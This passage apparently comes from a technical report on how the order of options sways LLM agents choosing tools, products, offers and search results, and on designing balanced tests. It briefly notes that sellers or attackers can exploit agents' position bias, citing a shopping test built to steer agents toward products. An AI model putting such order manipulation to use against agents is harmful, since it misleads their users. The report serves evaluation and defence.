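A few sentences of reasoning do not seem to be enough to prevent bias. The models in *BiasBusters* wrote a short chain of reasoning before each tool call, and those in ABxLab did so before every action, yet both studies found strong biases. Buecheler and colleagues asked only for a one-word reply, "Left" or "Right". Tests with so little reasoning may overstate the bias of an agent that reasons at length before it buys. They may be a better guide to cheap, fast agents, which developers have a financial reason to use for routine purchases and tool calls.

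## Whether order matters more for acting than for answering

Some of the largest order effects in recent studies come from agents choosing tools and products, and some of the smallest come from models answering questions. Li and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only about two points depending on where the right document appeared among 20. This difference may not come from acting itself, because the studies also used different models, materials and measures. Many of the product choices were near-ties, where the additive model predicts a large order effect whether or not the language model has to act.

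A fair comparison would use the same model, evidence and change of order, and vary only whether the model has to act. Suppose a model reads full descriptions of two restaurants, Rosa's and Luna, and says which is better, and putting Rosa's first makes it 5 percentage points more likely to pick Rosa's. Suppose also that an agent built on the same model has to look up both restaurants, read about them and book one, and putting Rosa's first makes it 30 points more likely to book Rosa's. If both ended up with the same information, the need to act accounts for the extra 25 points. It is hard to ensure that they have the same information, because an agent that chooses what to read may book before it has read everything.

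### Searching for evidence or receiving it all at once

Xiao and Yu came closest to such a comparison in their experiment with search results and invented facts. They asked ten models 200 questions each. One question, who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, came with a collection of 20 short documents. Three supported the right answer, Ines Ashdown; two supported the wrong answer, Maren Morrow; and 15 were about other things.

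The agent could search the collection or open a document, and had to answer after three calls. Its first search returned short previews of three documents, one naming Morrow, one naming Ashdown and one about somebody else. Each model got the question with the Morrow and Ashdown previews in both orders. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched once, opened both of those documents and replied that the sources conflicted.

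For comparison, the models also answered without tools, from a prompt containing all five relevant documents in full. One version of the prompt began with a document supporting the wrong answer, and the other began with a document supporting the right one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model gave the wrong answer when a document supporting it came first.

| Model | Searching (95% interval) | Full evidence | Searches ending in a refusal to choose |
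|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 (58 to 72) | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 (38 to 52) | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 (27 to 42) | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 (26 to 40) | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 (20 to 33) | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 (15 to 28) | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 (11 to 23) | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 (7 to 23) | 0.0 | 14% |
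| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (3 to 17) | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 (4 to 12) | 0.0 | 89% |

When the models searched, the effect ranged from 7.6 to 66 points, and Xiao and Yu detected it in nine of the ten models. The exception, Fable 5, returned so many empty replies that its true effect could have been negative. When the models had the full evidence, Xiao and Yu detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next. For the other nine, the results ruled out a difference of more than five points in either direction.

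A model may have a low figure for searching because it often refused to choose, not because it resisted the order. Xiao and Yu counted a refusal as not adopting the wrong answer, and GLM-5 refused in 89% of its trials. When the wrong document came first, it chose an answer only about 17 times, and nearly all of those answers were wrong.

Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of acting, because the two conditions also differed in the evidence available. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant results had one document on each side and no calls left. A model with full evidence had three documents on one side and two on the other. The additive model predicts that a preference for the first position will change answers most often when the evidence is tied. The search condition might therefore have produced a larger order effect even if acting made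 no difference.

The two full-evidence prompts also differed in more than their first document, because Xiao and Yu shuffled the other four documents separately for each version. This adds noise, but probably not enough to hide effects as large as those in the search condition.

A bigger worry is that measuring only how often models adopt the wrong answer can miss other effects of order. With full evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never gave the wrong answer in either order. But it gave the right one 141 times out of 200 when a right document came first and 125 times when a wrong one did, and it mostly refused to choose in the rest. GLM-5's right answers likewise fell from 73 to 60. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, order mattered even when the models had all the evidence, and putting a wrong document first made them refuse more often.

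Agents sometimes adopted the wrong answer even after reading both sides. When a document supporting the wrong answer came first, GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document supporting the right answer in 193 of 200 trials, but still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those. Failing to read the better evidence therefore cannot fully explain its errors, though it seems to explain many of Opus 5's.

The three-call limit may explain more of Opus 5's result. In an early version of the experiment, the program checked the limit only between turns, so a model that made several calls at once could exceed it. Opus 5's order effect was 7 points in that version and 36 points when the program enforced the limit on every call. None of the other nine models' effects changed by more than about eight points, perhaps because those models seldom made several calls at once. Both versions added a document at the top of the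 page instead of swapping two documents, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table.

### Stopping at the first acceptable offer

A model answering a question usually receives all its material before it replies, but an agent also decides when it has seen enough. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, models accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1, the least affected, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors.

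Frontier models in the same study chose almost evenly from a list of search results. Both tests ended in a purchase, so the need to act cannot explain why these models were so much more sensitive to the order of offers. One obvious difference is that the list arrived all at once, while the offers came one at a time and the agent could pay before it had seen the rest. (Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did have a strong list preference. It chose the last of three identical restaurants 57% of the time.)

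In question answering, the model has the same material in its context whatever the order. But an agent may accept an offer before the next one arrives, in which case the order affects which offers it reads as well as when it reads them.

Taking the first of several equally good offers does the user no harm, but the market study gives some indirect evidence of harm when offers differ. Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 and measured the customers' total benefit, which is the value of orders that met their needs minus the prices they paid. In the larger restaurant market, this benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact less suitable businesses and then accept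 their offers because those offers arrived early, but they did not test this explanation separately.

A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also stopped searching too soon in *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents in online shops designed to steer them towards particular products. In a hard version of the test, the best product was far down 88 pages of results. At a high reasoning setting, the model failed 50 of these tasks. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the request but was not the best available.

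Agents searched more widely in the successful runs, but in both successful and unsuccessful runs they often stated that they had searched enough. Stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are a fair sample of the rest. It becomes a weakness when the shop controls the order, because the shop then decides which products the agent considers.

### Early choices that persist

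An agent's first choice can also influence later ones. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that models tend to reuse tools they chose earlier in a conversation. The tendency persisted through intervening exchanges with the user and sometimes led models to choose the wrong tool.

Suppose an agent picks one of five equivalent weather services because it is listed first, and the user then makes nine more weather requests. If the agent keeps using that service, all ten calls go to a service it chose arbitrarily. Shuffling the list before each request would do little to spread the calls across the five services. Some reuse is sensible because a tool that has worked once will probably work again, but that is no reason to call a tool that cannot do the new job.

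Agents can settle on a partner just as quickly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times in a row which of two other agents, one better than the other, to delegate a task to. Across 30 such runs, agents typically settled on one partner within the first few rounds and kept to it, even when it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that keeps testing the less-used option mostly chose the better partner. The experiment did not vary the order of a list, but it shows that early events can strongly affect later choices.

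Xiao and Yu's dead-end histories showed that agents can also stay on an unproductive line of search. In one example, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded, but the earlier searches had followed the event's organising committee to an unrelated company. Qwen3-Next, the most affected model, switched to a productive search in every trial without history, in 87% after neutral steps and in 23.5% after the ten dead-end steps. Two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end than after neutral steps.

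Describing the earlier work as another assistant's made no detectable difference for any model, so agents' persistence does not seem to depend on the work being their own. A simpler explanation is that they continue whatever approach is already in the context.

In an exploratory version, the agents produced the misleading history themselves, because their first five searches returned pages that favoured the dead end. Opus 5 continued long enough to make an undistorted search in 199 of 200 trials, and then switched 85% of the time. Qwen3-Next usually stopped before that point. It made an undistorted search in only 25 trials but switched in 24 of them, so it was evidently able to change direction.

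A user's mistaken suggestion can have a similar effect. In another test, the question came with a sentence naming the wrong person, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure". The user then asked the agent to check, and the agent had eight calls to do so. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 34 for Qwen3-Next and 15 to 22 for three other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

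Searching made the problem worse for the two GPT models because the suggestion changed what they found. Luna's searches turned up a document supporting the right answer in 76% of trials without the suggestion, but only 20.5% with it. Luna included the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and the search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents about the wrong person. Telling the models to look for evidence against the leading answer restored most of the lost accuracy in both.

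The other models failed at different points. Qwen3-Next still found most of the opposing documents but opened far fewer of them. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened them about as often as before but gave more wrong answers. This last failure does not depend on searching, so it could also occur in a model given all the documents in its prompt.

The dead ends and wrong suggestions show what can happen after an order effect sends an agent in the wrong direction, though they are not order effects themselves. If the first search result is misleading, the agent may base its next query on it, and the query after that too.

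### Sequence without action

Models can also have this kind of trouble in conversations without tools. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared how 15 models performed when they received complete instructions at once and when simulated users revealed the same requirements over several messages. Across six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations. The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, attempt a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily. Their best runs became somewhat worse, but the larger change was a wider gap between their best and worst runs.

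The models' own replies seem to be part of the cause. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the comparison with school maths problems and found that removing the models' earlier replies from the context partly restored performance. In some conversations, a detail the model invented early on carried through to the final answer. In others, a reasoning mistake led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

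These experiments show that the same information can produce worse results when it comes in stages, even if the model only replies. They did not rearrange the messages, so they do not measure an order effect directly. People showed a related pattern in Qiao and Lagnado's criminal case, where order had a detectable effect only on those who judged the evidence piece by piece.

### Several decisions in a row

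When a task takes several steps, order can cause a mistake at each one. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured how quickly this risk adds up. A decision model is a language model adapted to take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Developers use decision models for quick jobs inside larger systems, such as picking an agent's next tool call.

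The researchers tested ten decision models on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on websites. At each step, the model had to pick the right element of the page, such as a button or a text field, from ten candidates. They ran each task with the candidates in ten different orders, so that every candidate took every position once. They then calculated how much of its average success each model kept when it had to be right in every order.

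On tasks with at least five steps, the most robust model, Mammoth 27B, retained at the first step 88.8% of its average success. By the fifth step, counting only runs in which every choice so far was right, it retained 53.8%. Eight of the ten models retained less than half by then.

This decline is about what we would expect from multiplying the accuracy of each step. Suppose a model picks the right element 80% of the time on average and 71% of the time in every order, so that it retains 88.8% of its average accuracy. If the steps are independent, it gets five in a row right 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time on average and 0.71⁵ = 18% of the time in every order, so it retains about 55%, or 0.888⁵. Retention after n steps is therefore roughly rⁿ, where r is the retention at one step. A model that retained 98% at each step would retain only 36% after 50 steps.

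The close match between 53.8% and 55% could be partly luck, because it rests on few tasks. Mammoth picked the right element only 65% of the time on average, which implies that it got five in a row right in about 20 of the 190 long tasks (11%). The loss is also smaller in absolute terms. Mammoth completed 14.2% of all 300 tasks, including the short ones, on average and 10.3% in every order.

In this test, the researchers gave the model the correct earlier actions at every step, so a wrong click never led it to the wrong page. Order sensitivity could therefore build up only through multiplication. A real agent has to continue from the results of its mistakes, so order could do more damage, though the agent might also notice a mistake and go back.

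The same arithmetic applies to answering when a model must get all five questions on a quiz right. Retention falls in both cases because success depends on several decisions, and agents' tasks have this form more often than questions do.

The models' paths through the websites also diverged. For nine of the ten models, two different orders had more than a 50% chance of leading to different sequences of choices by the tenth step. For the most robust model, the chance was 46.6%. An evaluator who compares only the final outcomes of long tasks may miss much of this divergence, because many of the differing paths fail anyway.

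### Single actions compared with hard questions

If acting itself made models more sensitive to order, order should affect their choice of a web element more than their answer to a question. Liu and colleagues gave the same decision models MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options. The models retained 35.8% to 86.5% of their average accuracy on these questions and 34.2% to 93.2% on single web actions. The table compares the two tasks for five of the models and gives the chance that two different orders produced different choices.

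| Model | Retained, questions | Retained, web actions | Two orders differ, questions | Two orders differ, web actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 87% | 93% | 11% | 5% |
| Jev | 86% | 86% | 10% | 9% |
| Elephant 9B | 83% | 89% | 14% | 7% |
| d3-mini 4.5B | 80% | 83% | 16% | 12% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 62% | 67% | 38% | 21% |

All five models were at least as stable on the web actions as on the exam questions, and most were more stable. This is good evidence that calling a choice an action does not make it more sensitive to order. It doesn't show that agents are safe from the other problems, because the decision models did not search, decide when to stop or deal with the results of their choices. The two tasks also differ in subject matter, so the comparison could still hide a small effect of acting.

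An agent may also appear more sensitive to order than a model taking a test because it often chooses from a longer list. An exam question usually has four to ten options, while an agent may have to choose among hundreds of tools. When sorting users' requests by type, the OpenAI system retained 97.8% of its accuracy with 4 options but 44.2% with 151. On a similar task, Intern-Decision 4B retained 96.8% with 4 options and 7.5% with 60.

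Part of this drop comes from how the researchers measured it. They tested as many orders as there were options, so with 151 options the model had to be right 151 times to count as right in every order. Any two of those orders gave different answers only 13.5% of the time, well below the system's 38% on the exam questions. More options probably do increase the effect, but the retention figures make the increase look steeper than it would be for a typical user.

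### Looking again

Agents also have an advantage over answering models because they can search again, reopen a page or ask another business for a price. Opus 5 recovered from five misleading searches in most trials. Wadi and Ma's shopping agents showed less position bias in their final choices when they reasoned longer.

The ability to look again helps only if the agent uses it well. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents built on two models, Nemotron and Qwen3.5. When the agents searched unaided, the page with the correct answer appeared in their results in 31% to 44% of runs. When the researchers put that page at the top of the first results, the agents saw it listed in every run but opened a source that settled the question in only 36% to 46% of them.

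Moving the page raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5, with a 95% interval from 6 to 38. The estimated gain for Nemotron was 10 points, with an interval from −4 to 25, so the move may not have helped it. The change also made the page visible in many runs where the agent would not otherwise have found it, so the gain is not due to order alone. Still, the result makes an agent's ability to check less reassuring, because these agents often left the best evidence unopened at the top of the page.

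### Separating sequence from action

On this evidence, acting itself seems to matter less than the conditions that usually come with it. Order affected single web actions no more than it affected hard questions. Models that chose evenly from a list of businesses strongly favoured the first offer when offers came one at a time, and models did worse in conversations without tools when information came in stages. Limits on how much a model can inspect probably matter too, since a stricter limit on calls greatly increased the order effect in Opus 5. Such limits cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the better evidence and still often chose the wrong answer.

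These comparisons come from different models and tasks, so the conclusion is tentative. An evaluator could test it more directly by recording which documents an agent opens, then giving the same model those documents in the same order in a single prompt. In a third condition, the model would receive them one at a time but could not choose what came next. If the order effect appeared in the third condition but not in the single prompt, receiving the documents one at a time would be enough to cause it. If it appeared only when the agent chose its own documents, the evaluator would have to examine how the agent searches and when it stops.

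## Choosing which orders to run

Ten tools can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so an evaluator can nearly always test only a small selection of them. The best selection depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Average, deployed or worst order

An evaluator may want to know how an agent behaves on average across arbitrary orders, how it behaves in the orders its users will actually get, or how badly it does when the order suits it least. Averages over arbitrary orders and over deployed orders have the same form. If p(o) is the probability that the agent picks the right tool when the list is in order o, and w(o) is the weight of that order, then

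average = sum of w(o) × p(o) over all orders o

Arbitrary orders all have the same weight. For a deployed system, an order's weight is the share of real requests in which it occurs, so if the software always sorts its tools alphabetically, the alphabetical order has all the weight. The worst case is the lowest p(o), however rare that order is.

These figures can differ widely. In Liu and colleagues' web tasks, OpenAI's Decisions API completed 8.3% of tasks with the candidates in their original order and an average of 8.9% across ten shuffled orders, but it completed only 3.0% of tasks in all ten. Running only the original order would have given a close estimate of the average, but it would not have shown how many successes depended on the order.

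The effect under the order used in deployment can also differ sharply from the average across orders. In Buecheler and colleagues' balanced trials, the line "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6% of the price to GPT-4o overall, but 6.1% when the product with the line came first and 0.9% when it came second. If a shop always lists that product first, 6.1% is the relevant figure. The researchers therefore describe their results as behaviour under a balanced mix of orders, not as a preference independent of position.

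Averaging over arbitrary orders works well for comparing two models or testing which tool description is more persuasive. Someone about to release an agent should test it with the orders it will see in deployment, preferably taken from logs, and repeat the test when a new tool changes the list. The worst-case order matters most when a mistake would be serious, or when a seller or attacker can choose the order. If the order is informative, as in a relevance ranking, the evaluator should keep it unless the aim is to measure how much the agent relies on it.

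### What each design controls

The table compares the usual designs for a list of options whose order is arbitrary. The number of runs is for one request and excludes any repeats to measure sampling noise.

| Design | Runs, 4 tools | Runs, 10 tools | What it balances | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | 1 | Nothing | Confuses a tool's appeal with its slot's |
| Random orders | Any number | Any number | Everything, on average | Small samples are uneven by chance |
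| An order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Which of any two tools comes first | Middle tools never reach the ends |
| Cyclic Latin square | 4 | 10 | Position | Tools keep nearly the same neighbours |
| Williams square | 4 | 10 | Position and immediate neighbours | Can still miss the worst order |
| All permutations | 24 | 3,628,800 | Everything | Cost |

A fixed order is the right choice when the system will use only that order. Otherwise, a tool may win because of its position, and running more requests in the same order will reduce random error but not this bias.

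Random orders are easy to produce and work well in large numbers. If an evaluator draws one order for each of 1,000 requests, each of four tools will come first about 250 times, usually between 223 and 277. With only eight draws, there is a 38% chance that at least one tool never comes first. One random order per request is enough only for estimating averages, so to find out whether a different order would have changed the agent's choice, the evaluator has to run the same request in at least two orders.

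With two tools, swapping them covers both orders. With longer lists, reversing the order puts every tool before every other tool once, which cancels any bonus that rises or falls steadily down the list. It does not cancel a U-shaped bonus. In ABCD and its reverse, DCBA, tools A and D are at the ends both times, so an agent that favours both ends would appear to prefer them.

Running every possible order is practical for lists of up to four items, or perhaps five, which have 120 orders. It is also the only design certain to include the worst order. Liu and colleagues measured what a smaller set misses by testing Kev, a nine-billion-parameter decision model, on 300 MMLU questions. Kev answered 65.3% of them correctly in all four orders of a Latin square, but only 61.0% in all 24 possible orders. On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the share answered correctly in every order tested fell from 39% with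 ten Latin-square orders to 35% with 50 random ones. A Latin square therefore gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. An evaluator who cares mainly about the worst case should use any remaining runs to try new orders on the questions the model has so far always answered correctly, since the others already count as failures.

A few random orders may be enough for a quick first look. In a trial on medical questions, Paruchuri and colleagues found that testing three orders revealed most of the changed answers that testing six did.

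### Four equivalent tools

Suppose an agent can call any of four equivalent weather services, A, B, C and D. The simplest balanced design starts with one order and repeatedly moves the first tool to the end:

- A B C D
- B C D A
- C D A B
- D A B C

Each tool takes each position once, so a fixed bonus for the first slot helps all four equally. But B comes directly after A in three of the four rows, and never directly after C or D. The causal mask lets the model's representation of B draw on whatever precedes it, so A can affect that representation in those three rows.

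A Williams square, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, also balances immediate neighbours:

- A B D C
- B C A D
- C D B A
- D A C B

Every tool still takes each position once, and now it also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. The third row reverses the first and the fourth reverses the second, so every tool also comes before each of the others in two of the four rows.

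The square is built by numbering the tools from 0 to 3 and counting in a circle, so that 0 follows 3. The first row, A B D C, is 0, 1, 3, 2, and its steps are +1, +2 and +3. Each later row adds 1 to every number, which leaves the steps unchanged. Because no step occurs twice within a row, no tool follows the same neighbour in two rows. In the cyclic square, every step is +1, which is why B keeps following A.

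Suppose, for example, that the agent picks each service 25% of the time, except that B's share rises to 45% when B comes directly after A, perhaps because A's vague description makes B look better. B directly follows A in six of the 24 possible orders, so its true average is 25 + 20 × 6/24 = 30%. The Williams square has B directly after A in one row of four and also gives 30%. The cyclic square has B directly after A in three rows of four and gives 25 + 20 × 3/4 = 40%, so the evaluator would greatly overestimate B's appeal.

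Some evidence suggests that such effects matter in practice. When Liu and colleagues averaged a decision model's answers over several orders to make them more stable, rotations worked less well than random orders on longer lists. With 60 options, accuracy still fell by 3.9 points in the worst case after averaging over all 60 rotations, but by 2.8 points after averaging over eight random orders. On the web tasks, which had ten options, the drops were 5.8 points with rotations and 4.4 with random orders. The researchers suspect that rotation preserves some bias because it keeps the options in the same relative order. The differences are small, and the 60-option results come from only 200 questions.

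No set of four orders can balance everything. In the Williams square above, A comes first only in the row A B D C, so an evaluator cannot tell whether A did well there because it was first or because of how the other three were arranged. An evaluator can fix this by assigning the tools to the letters differently for each request. The 24 possible orders divide into six Williams squares, so using a different square for each of six requests covers every order once. This takes 24 runs, instead of the 144 needed to run every order on every request. With an odd number of tools, the standard method needs two squares, so five tools take ten orders.

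### Balancing across questions

An experiment can spread the orders in a Latin square across questions instead of running every order on each question. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas about subjects such as family, work and education. Each dilemma came with ten reasonable answers, each written to reflect the values of a different group of societies without naming the group. The answers were arranged using a separate ten-by-ten Latin square for each subject. Judging by the total number of choices, each model saw each dilemma once, so the balance comes from using the ten orders on different dilemmas. This takes a tenth as many runs as showing every dilemma in all ten orders.

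Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, at 20.2% on average, while the Eastern European answer got 5.6%. Because each kind of answer appeared about equally often in every position, a preference for early positions cannot explain this gap.

The models still chose answers in early positions more often. For nine of the ten groups, first position accounted for more of the answer's wins than the 10% an even spread would give. For the Eastern European answer, first position accounted for 15.5% of wins and eighth position for 6.4%. These figures imply that the models chose this answer about 8.7% of the time when it came first and 3.6% when it came eighth. If it had come first in every dilemma, its measured popularity would have been about 50% higher.

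Rahman and Salam call the remaining position effects negligible and credit the Latin square for keeping them low. They also suggest that better randomisation could reduce the extra choices in first position. But balancing or randomising the order only keeps a model's position bias from favouring one answer over another across the whole experiment. The bias remains, so the model's answer to a single dilemma can still depend on the order. The experiment also cannot measure how often that happens, because no model saw the same dilemma twice.

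### Labels, content and treatment

Position is often not the only thing that needs balancing. If an evaluator wants to know whether a sales line attracts agents, the line is the treatment, meaning the thing whose effect the experiment measures. It has to move between products independently of their positions. Buecheler and colleagues did this with four arrangements of each pair of products:

| Arrangement | Product with the sales line | Its position | Runs |
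|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First | 6 |
| 2 | A | Second | 6 |
| 3 | B | First | 6 |
| 4 | B | Second | 6 |

All 24 runs were repeated at each price. Without the third arrangement, a line might have seemed to work because product A was better, and without the second, because the line always came first.

The design still ties labels to positions. The model had to reply "Left" or "Right", and the first product was always "Left", so the experiment cannot separate a preference for the first slot from a preference for the word "Left". Repeating each arrangement with the labels swapped would double the number of arrangements to eight. For the four weather services, an evaluator could run each row of the Williams square with four rotations of the labels, so that every service appears once in each combination of position and label. This takes 16 runs per request. If that is too many, randomizing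 the tools' labels on each run will balance them approximately.

Features of the content can cause the same confusion. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model chose the blue option 65% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording, and also favoured the first option. If the blue option always came first, an evaluator could not measure the two biases separately. Evaluators should therefore also rotate colours, brand names and description lengths that are not part of the question, or keep them the same for every option.

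Before analysing the results, the evaluator has to translate each label back into the option it stood for. An agent that answers "B" in every order has chosen a different tool each time B stood for a different one, even though its answers look consistent. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore counted changes in the selected content rather than in the letter.

Questions that refer to position have to be left out, and they can be common. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded 52 of the 70 image questions in one collection. Tool descriptions can contain similar references, such as "use this if the tool above fails". An evaluator should search for these references before shuffling and either replace them with names or exclude the items that contain them.

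### Agents that take several steps

With an agent, the evaluator also has to decide how often to draw a new order. The evaluator can keep one order for a whole episode (one complete attempt at a task) or shuffle the list before every step. These methods can give different results even if the agent behaves identically at each step.

Suppose a task takes five steps, and the agent must choose between a good tool and a bad one at each step. It picks the good tool 80% of the time when that tool comes first and 50% when it comes second. An episode succeeds if all five choices are right. If the steps are independent and the order stays fixed, the agent succeeds in 0.8⁵ = 33% of episodes with the good tool first and 0.5⁵ = 3% with it second, or 18% on average. If the program shuffles the tools at every step, the agent has a 65% chance of choosing correctly each time and succeeds in 0.65⁵ = 12% of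 episodes. Both figures are correct, the 18% for a system that keeps one order throughout each episode and the 12% for one that shuffles at every step.

The choice should therefore match how the deployed system works. Most tool lists stay the same throughout an episode, so drawing one order per episode is usually more realistic. It also shows how a persistent bias builds up, for example, when ten weather requests in a row go to the same service. But each episode then tests only one order, so the evaluator needs more episodes, at least four per task with the Williams square.

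Shuffling at every step suits lists that change during an episode, such as the results of successive searches. It tests many orders in one episode, but it can hide a persistent position bias by spreading the agent's calls across the tools. It can also confuse the agent if the program numbers tools by position, because "tool 3" in the agent's history may no longer be tool 3 on the list. Giving each tool a fixed name avoids this problem.

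Liu and colleagues used the same order at every step when they scored whole web tasks. But each page had its own candidates, so this did not keep any particular button or link at the top throughout the task.

### When labels carry memory

Gambling experiments show why some arrangements have to stay fixed during an episode. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test, a player draws repeatedly from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but carry penalties large enough to lose money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. The player has to learn from experience which decks to avoid.

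*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes an 80-round version of the Iowa Gambling Task in which decks A and B are bad and decks C and D are good. If the labels are the same in every run, a model biased toward the letter C will score well before it has learned anything about the decks.

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the task to test whether writing an emotional story beforehand changed how agents played. Their models strongly preferred certain letters on the first draw, when they had no evidence about any deck. The researchers therefore shuffled the decks so that the two good ones could have any of the six possible pairs of letters. They say only that the shuffling was periodic, but it evidently took place between games, since their instructions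 told the agents that the order would not change during a game. They compared emotional and neutral games with the same deck order.

If the decks had moved to new letters in the middle of a game, the experiment would no longer have measured learning. An agent that had lost heavily on A and learned to avoid it would now be avoiding a different deck. An evaluator who wants to vary position during a game can keep each deck's letter and change only the order of the list, such as to D, A, C, B, so that what the agent remembers about each letter stays true.

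The shuffling reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and the first draw still affected later play. In one analysis, agents that had written an angry story did clearly worse than neutral ones in rounds 21 to 40 if their first draw came from a bad deck, but there was no significant difference if it came from a good deck. Because the models' bias towards certain letters largely determined the first draw, an experiment with one fixed order could have produced either result.

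The same problem is worse with an agent's history, because shuffling it creates a record that could not have happened. To measure the effect of order at one step, an evaluator can save a real history up to that step, then rerun only that step with the new list in different orders. To measure the effect on the whole task, the evaluator has to set the order before the episode begins and let the agent create its own history.

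### Saving and replaying the orders

The evaluator should give every model the same orders. If each model gets its own random draw, one may look better because its draw put more right answers in favourable positions. Shared orders also let the evaluator compare models directly on each question. Paruchuri and colleagues fixed their orders before running anything and reused them for all 18 models. Liu and colleagues used a fixed seed, a number that makes a random process repeatable, to generate a random Latin square for each question, and they used the same squares for every model.

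Saving the orders is safer than saving only the seed, because a different version of the software may produce a different shuffle from the same seed. The record should also include which label each option had and which runs repeated an earlier order. For example, some of Paruchuri and colleagues' questions came with only two documents, which have only two possible orders. The researchers repeated orders to keep six runs for every question, so a run count alone would overstate how many orders they tested.

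Mixing the orders throughout the schedule also guards against model updates during the experiment, such as the one Google made during the ACES shopping study. If the evaluator runs all the trials that list tool A first on Monday and all those that list tool B first on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model on Monday night, any change it causes will look like an order effect.

Missing answers can also undermine a balanced design. Liu and colleagues scored a question only if the model gave a usable answer in every order. OpenAI's system failed to do so on 19 of 200 questions with 60 options each, while Jev, a competing decision model, answered all 200. Dropping incomplete questions keeps the positions balanced, but the remaining questions may be easier than the full set and may differ between models. An evaluator should report how many questions each model lost and compare models on the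 questions they all completed. Failures that are more common in some orders than in others are themselves an order effect.

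## Measuring an order effect and its uncertainty

Suppose an agent chooses between two restaurants in each of 200 scenarios, and an evaluator runs every scenario once in each order. The agent picks the same restaurant both times in 140 scenarios, whichever restaurant comes first in 50, and whichever comes second in 10. An evaluator could correctly report an order effect of 30%, because the choice changed in 60 of the 200 scenarios, or of 20 points, because the agent favored the first position in 25% of scenarios and the second in 5%.

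### What each measure captures

The 30% is the flip rate, the share of scenarios in which the choice changed:

flip rate = (50 + 10) / 200 = 30%

The 20 points are the agent's lean towards the first slot, meaning the first slot's share of all choices minus the second slot's. The agent picked the first restaurant once in each of the 140 stable scenarios and twice in each of the 50, so the first slot got 240 of the 400 choices:

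lean = 240/400 − 160/400 = 60% − 40% = 20 points

The accuracy measures require a right answer. Suppose one restaurant in each scenario fits the request better, and the agent picked it in 120 of the 140 stable scenarios. In each of the 60 others, the agent was right in one order and wrong in the other. Then

- average accuracy = correct runs / all runs = (240 + 60) / 400 = 75%
- worst-case accuracy = scenarios right in every order / all scenarios = 120 / 200 = 60%
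- retention = worst-case accuracy / average accuracy = 60 / 75 = 80%

The recall standard deviation measures how much accuracy depends on where the right answer is. If rⱼ is the accuracy when the right answer is in position j, r̄ is the average of these figures and K is the number of positions, then

recall standard deviation = √(sum of (rⱼ − r̄)² / K)

Here the agent picks the better restaurant in 170 of 200 runs (85%) when that restaurant comes first and in 130 of 200 (65%) when it comes second, so the standard deviation of accuracy across the two orders is 10 percentage points.

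A position coefficient estimates the bonus b in the additive model of choice. If d is the quality gap in favour of Rosa's, the odds of picking the first slot are e^(d + b) when Rosa's is first and e^(b − d) when Luna is first. Multiplying them gives the odds of picking the first slot twice rather than the second slot twice, and d cancels:

e^(d + b) × e^(b − d) = e^(2b)

The observed ratio is 50 to 10, so b = ½ ln(5), or about 0.80. If the bonus is the same in every scenario, being first multiplies a restaurant's odds of being chosen by about 2.2.

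For longer lists, the conditional logit from the ACES shopping study estimates the position coefficients and their standard errors. Allouah and colleagues used 500 random pages in each of eight product categories. For Claude Sonnet 4, they estimated a top-row coefficient of 1.224 with a standard error of 0.046, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.13 to 1.31. This means placement in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.1 to 3.7.

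### Why two measures can disagree

The table compares these results with a second invented set, in which the 60 changed scenarios split evenly between the first and second slots.
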